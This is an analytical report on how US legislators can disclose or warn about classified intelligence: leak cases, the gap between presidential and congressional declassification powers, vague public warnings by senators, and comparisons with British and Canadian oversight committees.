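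Robert Torricelli's case was more serious and harder to judge. Torricelli was a New Jersey Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. In March 1995 he publicly linked a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll to the killings of Michael DeVine, an American innkeeper, and Efraín Bámaca, a captured guerrilla married to an American lawyer. Torricelli's source was Richard Nuccio, the State Department official whose treatment later led to the dispute over Section 306.

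The House secrecy oath was less than three months old when Torricelli disclosed the information. He argued that he had received it outside the Intelligence Committee and that his duty to the Constitution came first. The House ethics committee found the rules too unclear to punish him. Voters elected him to the Senate the next year.

Nuccio fared worse. The CIA withdrew his access to sensitive intelligence in December 1996, which made his job nearly impossible, and he resigned soon afterwards. Yet their disclosure had exposed a failure of oversight. The CIA dismissed two senior officers over its conduct in Guatemala, and a presidential review board found in 1996 that the agency had not kept Congress properly informed.

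### Later inquiries, and a prison sentence

In June 2002 CNN reported on two messages that the National Security Agency had intercepted the day before the September 11 attacks but translated only afterwards. Investigators suspected that Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had leaked them, which he denied. The Justice Department did not prosecute him and referred the matter to the Senate Ethics Committee, which ended its inquiry in 2005 without taking action.

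Devin Nunes stepped back from leading the House's Russia investigation in April 2017, when the House Ethics Committee began examining whether he had revealed classified information. The committee cleared him that December, after classification experts in the intelligence agencies concluded that what he had said was not classified. Consulting the agencies makes sense because they classify the information, but it would also give the executive branch considerable influence over the case if a member were accused of exposing an agency's misconduct.

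In June 2018, prosecutors charged James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's director of security for nearly three decades, with lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. He had told one of them about the committee's subpoena to Carter Page, the former Trump campaign adviser. Wolfe pleaded guilty to making one false statement and was sentenced to two months in prison.

The government never charged Wolfe with disclosing classified information. His case is therefore poor evidence that prosecutors punish staff for leaking, but it shows that someone can go to prison for another crime as a result of a leak investigation. During the investigation, the government secretly obtained a reporter's phone and email records.

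### Who bears the risk

Neither the full House nor the full Senate formally punished any of the five members who came under suspicion after 1974. Harrington lost access to one committee's files, and Leahy gave up his seat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. These cases are probably a small share of all leaks, because leakers who stay anonymous never face an inquiry. Members who reveal secrets openly, as Torricelli did, are much easier to punish, so the rules deter open disclosure more than private tips to reporters.

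Staff are more exposed to punishment than members. An aide cannot ask for a vote under Section 8 or make a floor speech. Her employer alone can dismiss her, and any immunity she shares with a member does not prevent this.

### Discipline and disclosures of wrongdoing

The argument for strict discipline is the one Ford made in 1975, that the executive branch will share less with a committee that might reveal its secrets. Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired the Government Operations Committee, said at its 1976 hearings that "some secrecy is vital" to the work of an intelligence committee as well as to the agencies. A member who discloses a secret on her own also overrides her colleagues. If she could ignore a lost vote under Section 8 without punishment, the president would have little reason to see the procedure as a safeguard.

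This argument is weaker when officials have lied to Congress or kept it uninformed, since they have already broken the trust the rules are meant to protect. Harrington also thought shared secrecy could corrupt the overseers. He compared it to blackmail, because a member who learns of dubious operations and stays silent becomes partly responsible for hiding them. Nedzi's inaction gave him a good example. Ribicoff himself expected disclosures to continue as long as people fundamentally disagreed about what the intelligence agencies should be doing.

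The rules barely distinguish exposing wrongdoing from leaking for advantage, apart from the word "lawful" in Resolution 400. Ethics committees could make the distinction when they choose a penalty by asking whether the information showed lawbreaking or lies to Congress, whether the member had first tried the authorized procedures, and whether she revealed more than she needed to.

By that test, Harrington would deserve leniency for his letters, though less for talking to a journalist. Torricelli exposed something important, but he does not seem to have asked his committee for a vote first. Leahy's disclosure would not qualify for leniency, although it was the least dangerous of the three.

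A member would still not know beforehand whether the ethics committee would agree that her disclosure was justified. That uncertainty would discourage some justified disclosures, but a guaranteed exemption would be worse, because any member could claim it, however mistaken she was.

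## Why can a president release secrets more easily than a legislator can?

A president can declassify an ordinary secret immediately and without anyone's agreement. A committee that wants to publish the same secret must go through Section 8 or clause 11(g), which can take weeks and may end in a vote of the full chamber. This gives presidents an advantage in public arguments about secret evidence, because they can release the parts that help them and keep the rest classified.

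The executive order on classified information contains long procedures for reviewing old documents but hardly any for releasing a particular secret today. The law professor David Pozen points out in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that the order neither forbids nor clearly allows officials to declassify something by telling it to a reporter. Most observers assume that a president may do this anyway unless a statute prohibits it.

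### Why governments leak their own secrets

Pozen uses "plant" for a disclosure that the president or his closest advisers arrange through an unnamed source. Such disclosures are often called authorized leaks. He coined "pleak" for the many disclosures that fall between plants and true leaks. For example, an aide might have the secretary of state's general approval to discuss a subject with a reporter but not have cleared the details with the White House.

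The government rarely prosecutes anyone for leaking to the press. Pozen counted about a dozen prosecutions in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917. Yet the Senate Intelligence Committee found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986. The committee attributed only 9 percent of them to Congress, though it had an interest in keeping that figure low.

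The usual explanation for why so few leakers are punished is that they are hard to catch and convict. Pozen argues that officials also choose not to try very hard, because leaks help disguise plants, the secrets that the White House deliberately gives to reporters. If the government punished every leak it had not approved, readers would assume that the White House was behind any secret that still reached the newspapers. Reporters would look like its mouthpieces, and the president could no longer credibly deny being the source.

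Pozen's main example is the CIA's drone strikes in Yemen. Unnamed officials told reporters that Yemen's government had consented to the strikes. If the president approved those conversations, as Pozen supposes, he benefited in several ways. Americans learned roughly what their government was doing and heard a reassuring account of it. Yemen's leaders did not have to answer for an official American statement, and the CIA could still refuse to confirm or deny that it had any records of the program.

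Sagar (2013) replied that legal and technological limits and political pressure on elected leaders explain the leaks better. Pozen admits that he cannot directly establish what most officials intended, and he relied partly on about two dozen interviews, almost all anonymous. His theory is most convincing for plants. One White House official told him that every significant national security announcement came with "a structured layout of how we will do the leaking". Officials who plan leaks this way have an obvious reason not to want investigators asking who spoke to whom.

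Pozen also thinks that Congress benefits from leaks, because members can learn from the newspapers what the agencies are doing without investigating it themselves. This may help explain why legislators have done so little to make their own power to disclose secrets easier to use. He warns that if leaks stopped and only plants remained, a president could declassify selectively to serve a personal agenda. On his account, the main check on this is officials who break the rules by leaking, even though the members of two congressional committees are entitled to know many of the same facts.

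### The two versions of the Iraq estimate

In September 2002, as the Bush administration made its case for war with Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Such an estimate is supposed to give the combined judgment of all the intelligence agencies. The agencies finished it in weeks rather than the usual months. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the CIA released a public version, known as the white paper, one week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force.

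The white paper sounded much more certain than the classified estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* set out the changes that the Senate Intelligence Committee later criticized:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons stocks | At least 100 and possibly 500 metric tons, but "little specific information" | "A few hundred metric tons", without the caveat |
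| Drone aircraft | Probably meant to deliver biological weapons, though Air Force intelligence disagreed | No mention of the disagreement |
| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by bomb, missile, sprayer or covert agent | Added "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |
| Wording of judgments | "We judge" and "we assess" | Plain statements of fact |

Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they had removed phrases such as "we assess" for stylistic reasons. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, could not say who had added the words about the American homeland. Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, said the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario". The staff could not establish how this had happened, so the episode does not prove that anyone in the White House ordered the changes.

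A senator who had read both versions could vote against the war and say that the evidence had not convinced her. But she could not tell voters that the Air Force's experts doubted the claim about drones, because their doubts were still classified. Section 8 was almost useless here because, even with cooperative party leaders, its procedure would have taken nearly all the time left before the vote.

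Publishing the full estimate would not have given the public the truth about Iraq either. The Senate committee found that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the reports behind them (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The white paper hid the agencies' doubt, which voters most needed to know about.

The committee published its criticism in July 2004, more than a year after the invasion. Large parts of its discussion of the white paper were blacked out at first, according to the National Security Archive, because the CIA was reviewing them for declassification. The committee was partly responsible for this delay because it had kept those pages from the CIA until publication so that the agency could not release its own version first.

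### What Lewis Libby told a reporter

By July 2003 American forces had occupied Iraq, and Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, was publicly disputing the administration's claims that Iraq had tried to buy uranium. The CIA had sent him to Niger in 2002 to investigate a supposed deal, and he had concluded there wasn't one.

On July 8 Lewis Libby, chief of staff to Vice President Dick Cheney, met Judith Miller of the New York Times at a Washington hotel. Libby later described the meeting to a grand jury, and JURIST's *Libby testimony on Bush authorization of Iraq intelligence leak* (2006) includes a prosecutor's summary of his testimony. Cheney wanted him to give Miller the main conclusions of the classified estimate, which they thought would refute Wilson. Libby objected that the document was secret. Cheney then told him that President George W. Bush had authorized the disclosure, and Cheney's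 lawyer, David Addington, advised that the authorization amounted to declassifying the document.

The prosecutor added that Libby asked Miller to attribute his remarks about Wilson to a "former Hill staffer", meaning someone who used to work for Congress. If she had used that description, readers might have blamed Congress for a disclosure by the vice president's office.

The prosecutor, Patrick Fitzgerald, initially wrote that Libby was supposed to present Iraq's pursuit of uranium as one of the estimate's key judgments. Six days later, Fitzgerald (2006) wrote to the judge to correct that sentence. The New York Sun's *Fitzgerald Retreats on a Claim Critics Had Used Against Bush* explained that the claim was in the estimate but not among its key judgments. The correction matters because some newspapers had reported that Cheney told Libby to misstate the document.

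On July 18, 2003, ten days after the meeting, the White House officially released the key judgments and parts of the dissents. Its spokesman said the information "was just, as of today, officially declassified", according to In These Times. If Libby's account is right, the president had already declassified at least some of it. Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, had been pressing for formal declassification. The blog Progress Pond quotes Fitzgerald as saying that Hadley was trying to declassify "what Mr. Libby testified had already been declassified".

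For those ten days, Libby could discuss the estimate with a reporter, while a legislator who had read it could not have known that any of it was no longer secret. After July 18, members could quote only the published pages. The National Security Archive found in April 2006 that the government had officially declassified only 14 of the estimate's 93 pages, a finding beSpacific reprinted.

A president who publishes part of a document also cannot fully control what people do with it. The official release hurt the administration because readers could compare the key judgments with the white paper and see which caveats the white paper had left out, but they could do this only after the invasion.

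### The House report of 2025

In January 2017 the intelligence agencies published an assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election and that its president, Vladimir Putin, had wanted to help Donald Trump win. Devin Nunes, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, had his staff write a critique. According to a cover note on the committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025), the CIA had held the critique since the 116th Congress, which began in 2019. This may be one reason the committee's Republicans did not try to publish it under clause 11(g) after regaining the majority in 2023.

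On July 3, 2025, the new chairman, Rick Crawford, wrote to President Trump about the report. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, declassified it on July 22 and released it on July 23 "at the President's direction", according to ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025). The CIA and Democrats objected that the release would harm national security, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard bypasses CIA, declassifies GOP intel report on 2016 election*.

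The public usefully learned that the staff thought most of the 2017 assessment was sound, but that the judgment about Putin's preference for Trump broke professional standards for intelligence analysis (Pentchoukov, 2025). Fox News reported that the staff also complained that the assessment had left out intelligence suggesting that Putin expected Hillary Clinton to be a weaker president. Gabbard went much further and accused the Obama administration of a "treasonous conspiracy", according to the BBC's *Gabbard says declassified report 'exposes' Obama administration*. The BBC also noted that numerous intelligence reports had concluded that Russia wanted to help Trump.

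Readers of the report saw the secret evidence only as one party's staff had described it. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was well placed to judge whether that description was fair. In *Statement of Vice Chairman Warner on DNI Gabbard's Release* (Warner 2025), he called the report partisan and said that releasing it endangered "some of the most sensitive sources and methods" used against Russia. He could not identify those sources without adding to the danger, and he could not publicly cite any intelligence supporting the original assessment that was still classified. House Democrats had faced a similar problem when they answered the Nunes memo.

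### Do the usual defenses justify the difference?

In all three cases the executive branch chose when to release information and how much. Legislators who knew what was missing could say the public was getting a misleading picture, but they could not lawfully prove it outside Congress. They could have disclosed the missing information in a speech on the House or Senate floor without being prosecuted, though their colleagues could still have punished them.

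Defenders of presidential control point out that the president answers to the whole country. This is a good reason to let him decide, as long as voters know that he made the decision. Bush did not publicly acknowledge his part in the 2003 disclosure until April 2006, 17 months after he won reelection. He said then that he had "wanted people to see the truth", as the Los Angeles Times (2006) reported. Senator Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, asked why the acknowledgment had taken almost three years, according to The Washington Times (2006). Legislators also answer to voters, and representatives face election every two years.

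Diplomacy is a better reason to let the president release secrets quickly. He may need to warn an enemy or reassure an ally within hours, perhaps without an official statement, and no committee could do that. A quick reply from Congress might also spoil the message, for instance by exposing an ally's secret consent. But none of these three releases responded to a diplomatic emergency. The agencies had begun work on the white paper in May 2002, Libby was answering a domestic critic, and the House report was almost five years old.

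The president is also responsible for the agencies whose sources a disclosure might endanger, and he can consult people who know the risks. Most legislators know only some of the relevant facts, so they could do serious harm by mistake. This is a reason to give the president notice and a chance to object before Congress publishes anything, as Section 8 and clause 11(g) already do. The argument is less convincing when a president does not use the expertise available to him. Officials told Time that in 2003 Bush had left the method of release to others and had "no idea" whom Libby would be talking to. In 2025 Gabbard released the House report over the CIA's objections.

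These arguments justify letting a president release secrets faster than Congress can, but not making Congress's reply so slow. Congress has made one small change, which since 2013 has required officials to notify the intelligence committees when they make an authorized disclosure of intelligence to the press, although Pozen notes that the law does not define "authorized". Members should therefore learn of a plant sooner, but the law gives them no right to answer it.

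Congress could go further by adopting a shorter procedure for when the executive branch has already published part of a document. A committee could ask for the missing caveats and dissents, and the president could refuse only by identifying a specific harm. This procedure might have worked in October 2002, because the Air Force's disagreement about drones revealed little about American sources. It would have helped Warner less, since his main complaint was that the release had revealed too much.

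## How have legislators warned the public without revealing the secret?

Legislators who cannot publish a secret, or do not want to risk it, have signaled in other ways that something is wrong. They have written objections for the file, hinted in speeches, warned the public openly and asked the executive branch to declassify particular records. None of these methods requires a vote under Section 8 or clause 11(g), and a member who leaves the secret out of her warning runs little legal risk. But in the best-known cases, the public learned what the warning was about only when someone else revealed the secret.

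### Rockefeller's sealed letter

On July 17, 2003, Jay Rockefeller, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, went to a briefing on the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance program. Officials told the few senators present not to discuss it with anyone. That day Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he could not share the information with his staff or type it on his office computer (The Washington Times, 2005).

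"I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities," he wrote, as quoted in Shrader's *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. According to the longer extract in Media Matters (2006), the briefing had reminded him of an earlier Pentagon data-mining project, and he could not settle his concerns without independent legal or technical advice. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices as a record.

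The letter does not seem to have changed anything. The reporter James Risen, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, found no evidence that Cheney replied. The New York Times exposed the program in December 2005. After President Bush acknowledged it, Rockefeller could retrieve his copy of the letter and release it, according to NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*.

By then the letter was useful mainly as evidence about oversight. Bush had suggested that Congress had vetted the program through briefings, and Rockefeller could show that at least one senator had said at the time that he could not judge it. According to The Washington Times, the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, said he was "puzzled" by the letter and accused Rockefeller of feigning helplessness. Roberts had a point, since a vice chairman has more influence than most senators, but Rockefeller could hardly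 build support for an objection he was forbidden to explain to his colleagues.

### Hints about a secret law

Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, both members of the Intelligence Committee, protested publicly in May 2011, when the Senate was about to extend parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks. Section 215 let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The executive branch and the surveillance court had secretly interpreted "relevant" broadly enough to cover the phone records of nearly everyone in the country. These records showed who had called whom, when and for how long.

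The senators could not describe this reading of the law, so they said publicly that a secret reading existed. On May 24, Wyden asked on the floor how senators could hold a thoughtful debate about a law when its official interpretation was secret (Congressional Record's *Patriot Sunsets Extension Act of 2011* (2011)). Two days later he told the Senate there were "two PATRIOT Acts in America" (Congressional Record's *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011)). When Americans found out about the second one, he predicted, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". The Senate still extended the law for four years.

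Some outsiders worked out part of the secret. The two senators had drafted an amendment that mentioned a secret report the intelligence committees had received on February 2, 2011. *Wyden and Udall Want Obama to Admit to Secret Collection Program* (2011), a post on the blog emptywheel, inferred from the amendment's wording that the government was running a collection program based on a strained reading of the Patriot Act. That was correct, but the blog had no way to confirm it. Spencer Ackerman, a reporter who had interviewed Wyden, wrote in Forever Wars' *Ron Wyden Only Talks Like This* that he understood the interview only years later, when he was covering the leaked documents.

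The hints became more specific over time. In September 2011, Senators Wyden and Udall complained to the Justice Department, which had denied that the Patriot Act involved secret law, and warned that Americans would "eventually and inevitably" discover the gap between the public and official readings of the act, according to Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Udall To DOJ* (2011). In March 2012, they named section 215 in a letter to Attorney General Eric Holder and said the secret operation was less important to national security than officials claimed, as Common Dreams (2012) reported.

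At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false but could not contradict him without revealing the program. Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question the day before and gave him a chance to correct his answer after the hearing, but Clapper did not correct it publicly.

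On June 5, 2013, the Guardian published a court order for phone records. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given the order to the newspaper. Clapper then apologized to the Senate committee for his answer, which he called clearly erroneous. Wyden's question can't have been the main cause of the leak, because Snowden had first contacted journalists months before Wyden asked it. But the question might have helped to bring the secret out, since Snowden later described Clapper's testimony as a breaking point.

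The hints therefore achieved little in the two years before Snowden's disclosure, neither stopping the program nor producing a public version of the court's reasoning. Officials had promised in 2009 to release redacted versions of the court's important opinions, but the senators wrote in 2012 that this had produced "literally zero results" (Wyden's web page *Secret Law*). The hints did make the two senators more credible after the disclosure. By July 30, 2013, they were openly calling on the Senate floor for an end to the bulk collection of phone records (Congressional Record's *Ending Bulk Collection of Phone Records* (2013)), and in 2015 Congress ended it by law.

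### Mike Turner's alarm

Mike Turner, the Ohio Republican who then chaired the House Intelligence Committee, got a much quicker response. On the morning of February 14, 2024, he announced that his committee had let all members of Congress see information about a "serious national security threat", but he did not say what the threat was. He asked President Joe Biden to declassify everything about it so that the country could discuss what to do. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the statement surprised the White House.

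The secret came out a few hours later that day, when four people who had been briefed told the Associated Press that the intelligence concerned Russian anti-satellite weapons and that the capability was not yet operational (Fortune (2024)). On February 15 the White House confirmed that Russia had obtained a "troubling" anti-satellite capability, and said it could not directly cause physical destruction on Earth (Madhani and Miller (2024)).

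Turner disclosed almost nothing himself, but he alerted Washington's reporters to a secret worth finding that hundreds of members could read. The leaks also conflicted. Officials told PBS, in *National security warning reportedly involves Russian space weapon*, that Russia had recently launched a satellite, possibly nuclear-powered, that could jam American ones. Other reports described a plan to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. These are very different dangers, and the White House did not resolve the discrepancy that week.

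Even Turner's own party leader, House Speaker Mike Johnson, played the warning down, saying there was "no need for public alarm" (Singman (2024), in *House Intel Chair Turner warns of 'serious national security threat'*). Many people in Washington called Turner's statement "cryptic" (Diaz-Maurin (2024), in *US intelligence warns about Russia wanting nuclear weapons in space*). Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, asked Johnson to investigate Turner, accusing him of trying to build support for aid to Ukraine and for renewing a surveillance law. Turner did support Ukraine strongly, and the House was then deadlocked over the aid. This doesn't show that he exaggerated the threat, but the public had no way to tell whether he had. He remained chairman for the rest of that Congress.

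Turner had advantages that Wyden and Udall lacked in 2011. He chaired his committee, and he was warning about a Russian weapon. Officials were more willing to discuss that weapon than they would have been to confirm a secret American program.

### Asking for declassification

A member can also ask the executive branch to release particular records. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) lists several ways to ask, including the mandatory review that any citizen can request. Congress can order a review by statute, as it did in a law for fiscal year 2022 that covered information on the September 11 attacks.

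The route designed for legislators is the Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000. The president appoints five of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint the other four. Since 2010, the U.S. Code's *Public Interest Declassifications* has allowed a single member of the committee responsible for a subject to ask the board to consider whether records should be declassified or were properly classified. The board can take up the request without the president's permission, but it can only make recommendations to him.

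The Public Interest Declassification Board was active in 2026. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), both chambers had sent it requests. At its April meeting it spent much of its time on records related to one of two recent congressional requests (*PIDB Executive Session held on April 27, 2026* (2026)). On May 20 it voted to send the president recommendations on a set of classified records. *PIDB Executive Session held on May 20, 2026* (2026) does not identify the records. Seven members attended a meeting on October 29, including one whose term had expired that month. The law lets members stay for up to a year while they wait for a successor.

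The Public Interest Declassification Board's best-known campaign shows how slow the process can be. In 2021 the board asked President Biden to release records of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, including a summary of the daily intelligence briefings and interviews with former presidents and vice presidents (*Backlogs, Bottlenecks, and Delay* (2025)). Biden ordered a broad review that September, but the board wrote to President Trump on June 30, 2026, still asking for key records. A few months later, about 25 years after the attacks, the board (2026) announced that long-sought records were available to the public.

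This is a reasonable way to open historical files but a poor way to warn anyone about a current program. An agency head may refuse to show the board a record. If the record belongs to a special access program, the agency notifies the president's national security adviser, not the board, and explains the refusal to the relevant congressional committees. Under the same part of the U.S. Code, nobody can take the dispute to court.

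### Two warnings from Wyden in 2026

In a letter to CIA Director John Ratcliffe published on February 4, 2026, Wyden disclosed only that he had sent Ratcliffe a classified letter that day expressing "deep concerns about CIA activities" (Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Expresses "Deep Concerns about CIA Activities" in Classified Letter* (2026)). He told HuffPost that he could say no more. A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, said that Warner shared many of the concerns and had raised them with Ratcliffe, according to Common Dreams.

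Outsiders could not tell from Wyden's letter whether the CIA activities were at home or abroad, as The Independent noted in *Senator expresses 'deep concern' about CIA activity in cryptic letter*. On the same day, the Michigan Democrat Elissa Slotkin sent an open letter to the heads of four intelligence agencies. Slotkin (2026) feared that the administration was using the agencies against American citizens and asked for assurances that this was not happening. Wyden's letter did not indicate whether he shared this fear.

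Wyden's other warning that year was about a specific court ruling. On March 17, the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled on Section 702 of the surveillance law. Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages with Americans. In an April 13 letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) revealed that the ruling existed and had found "major compliance problems". He asked for its release before Congress voted on renewing Section 702.

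Newspapers soon reported that the court had objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires (IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, warned Wyden of "consequences" (The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA's Biggest Backers* (2026)). But Cotton and Warner agreed to press the administration to publish the ruling by May 15.

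The administration did not publish the ruling. The Senate had written Section 8 for this kind of refusal, but there is no sign that the committee held a vote. The administration also missed a September 13 legal deadline to release the ruling or a summary of it. On October 26, Wyden and Adam Schiff, by then a senator, demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accused the administration of breaking the law, and EPIC, a privacy group, sued to obtain the text.

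Wyden's campaign had not produced the ruling by late October, and it probably did little to cause the lapse of Section 702 on June 12. House Democrats refused to extend Section 702 mainly because they objected to the acting intelligence director. Collection still continued under the court's March order.

### Why a vague warning is hard to use

| Warning | What the public learned | How soon | Cost to secrecy | Cost to the member |
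|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller's letter, 2003 | Nothing until the press exposed the program | 29 months | None | A public attack by his chairman |
| Wyden and Udall's hints, from 2011 | That a secret reading of the law existed; Snowden revealed the program | Two years for the program | Small | No formal penalty |
| Turner's alarm, 2024 | Roughly what Russia was developing | One day | High, because of the leaks that followed | Criticism and a call for an inquiry |
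| Wyden on the CIA, 2026 | That he was worried | Same day | Almost none | No formal penalty |
| Wyden on the court ruling, 2026 | That the ruling existed; the press reported its gist | Weeks | Moderate, mostly through the press | A threat of "consequences" |

A warning that gives no details is hard to believe because nothing could prove it wrong. Readers can judge only the person who gives it, and a new member has no record of past warnings to judge. Wyden has an unusually good reputation. Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren* claims that all his cryptic warnings have eventually proved right, and his record on phone surveillance is good evidence that he does not invent problems. But the public can check a warning only after the secret comes out, so any mistaken ones may still be undiscovered.

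Ackerman goes further and suggests that the vaguer Wyden is, the worse the problem must be. But extreme vagueness may show only that very few people are allowed to know about the program, not that it is dangerous.

Vague warnings also make it hard for the public to know what to do. After Turner's statement, people could not tell whether they faced an attack that week or a weapon that Russia might finish in several years. After the CIA letter, even voters who trusted Wyden could not tell which activity to oppose or which bill to support. His warning about the court ruling was easier to act on because he had identified a document, and Congress had already set a date for its release. Reporters could count the days of delay, and a privacy group knew what to sue for.

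Other legislators are best able to act on a vague warning, since they may be able to check it. On June 3, 2026, as the Senate prepared to vote on Section 702, Wyden told his colleagues that he had left a classified letter describing the court's findings in the Senate's security office, and urged them to read it with their cleared staff. Voters could not see the letter but could ask their senators whether they had read it before voting.

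## How do other democracies publish their legislatures' findings on secret services?

In Britain and Canada, the prime minister makes the final decision on what the committee overseeing the secret services may publish. These vetoes have delayed reports more than they have suppressed them. Germany's parliamentary panel can publish its own judgments if two-thirds of the members present agree, but it must protect the secrets behind them. In the Netherlands, experts outside parliament write the public reports. None of these countries has a standing procedure like Section 8 or clause 11(g), which let a chamber of Congress overrule the president, but all four still publish serious criticism of their secret services.

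### Britain's committee and the prime minister's veto

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, which appoint them from the prime minister's nominees. The members see highly classified material. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, they commit a crime if they disclose intelligence information without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm.

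Until 2013 the committee reported only to the prime minister. According to the official notes on the *Justice and Security Act 2013* (2013), it must now report to Parliament every year and may report on anything else within its functions. The committee sends each report to the prime minister first. It must remove anything that the prime minister, after consulting the committee, thinks would harm the work of the agencies or the other bodies the committee oversees.

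The act sets no deadline for the prime minister's answer and gives Parliament no vote on it. The prime minister also only has to find harm, whereas an American president who objects under Section 8 must certify that the harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

In practice the two sides bargain over the text. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2021) explains that the agencies must "demonstrate clearly" how publishing a passage would do damage before the committee agrees to cut it. The published text otherwise matches the classified one, and marks show where passages were cut. In 2014, by contrast, the White House sometimes asked the Senate committee to remove even such marks. But the British committee also writes a few reports for the prime minister alone, according to its web page *Reports*.

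A committee working under this veto can still embarrass the government. In June 2018 the British committee reported that, after the September 11 attacks, British officers had kept supplying questions to foreign services in 232 cases where they knew or suspected that those services were mistreating prisoners. The inquiry was incomplete because Prime Minister Theresa May's government would not let the committee question the officers it wanted.

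### The Russia report

The committee began its inquiry into Russian activity in Britain in 2017. According to the Institute for Government, a research organization in London, it looked at possible interference in the 2014 referendum on Scottish independence and the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The committee finished its report in March 2019, worked with the agencies on redactions for months, and sent the text to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on October 17.

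On November 6, Parliament dissolved for an election before Johnson had approved the committee's report. The committee's chairman, Dominic Grieve, said prime ministers normally replied within ten days. The government said it was following its usual checks. Johnson cleared the report on December 13, the day after he won the election.

By then the committee had ceased to exist along with the old Parliament, so it could not publish the report. Johnson had to nominate new members before Parliament could appoint them, and the new committee did not meet until July 2020. It published the report on July 21, nine months after Johnson had received it.

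The report criticized the government for not looking for evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum. Voters might have wanted to know this in the December 2019 election, when the main issue was how to carry out the referendum's result. Johnson may not have intended to keep it from them, but he could do so without using his veto. He had no deadline for his answer, so a three-week delay until the dissolution was enough to prevent publication before the election.

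Publication can also be delayed for less political reasons. The Intelligence and Security Committee's latest annual report, announced in its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), covers two years because another election interrupted the committee's work in 2024.

### A committee with the last word

In 2026 Britain tried a different arrangement for papers about Peter Mandelson, its former ambassador to Washington. The House of Commons wanted to know how the government had vetted and appointed him despite his links to Jeffrey Epstein. On February 4 it passed a humble address, a formal request to the king that obliges ministers to produce documents. The government accepted a compromise under which papers whose release might harm national security or international relations would go to the Intelligence and Security Committee.

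The compromise left room for a dispute about who would decide. At a meeting on February 26, the committee told officials that Parliament had meant the committee to be the "final arbiter". Later that day, the officials confirmed in writing that neither the prime minister nor anyone else in government could overrule a decision to publish, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2026) of that date.

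The committee used this power cautiously. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2026) of March 11 records that its first decision, on March 5, was to order a redaction. Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog* reports that by May the committee had made final decisions on redactions to 337 documents.

The committee also complained that the government was making further cuts for reasons other than security, such as to hide personal data and the names of junior civil servants. A committee's final say on national security evidently does not prevent such cuts. The committee did not think the Commons had allowed them and said the government was applying them "far too broadly".

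The government published papers on March 11 and June 1. Little (2026), the senior official in charge of the release, wrote to the committee on November 5 that the police had cleared more documents, which she expected to be ready before Christmas. Others remained secret because the police feared that publishing them would prejudice an investigation.

This is the best evidence from Britain that legislators can responsibly decide what is too dangerous to publish. The evidence is limited because officials decided which documents the request covered and which to refer to the committee, and many of the documents concerned an appointment rather than a secret operation. The prime minister also keeps his veto over the committee's own reports.

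### Canada's prime minister can cut a report but not keep it

Canada created its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) in 2017. Its members come from both houses and hold security clearances, but it is not a committee of Parliament. Michel Bédard, a lawyer for the House of Commons, said in testimony published by openparliament.ca that it is a statutory body that works outside the parliamentary framework.

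In Canada, a committee of parliamentarians known as NSICOP sends its reports to the prime minister. Under the Government of Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017), the prime minister may, after consulting the committee's chair, order a revised version to prevent injury to national security, national defence or international relations, or to protect confidential legal advice or litigation material. The revised version must indicate how much has changed and why.

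The Canadian prime minister must then put the report before both houses within 30 sitting days, whereas a British prime minister has no such deadline. Because only sitting days count, an election can delay the report for months. NSICOP delivered its 2024 annual report on March 4, 2025, and had to submit it again to the new prime minister after that spring's election. Parliament received it on September 15, more than six months after the first delivery, according to NSICOP's *2024 Annual Report of the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians* (2025).

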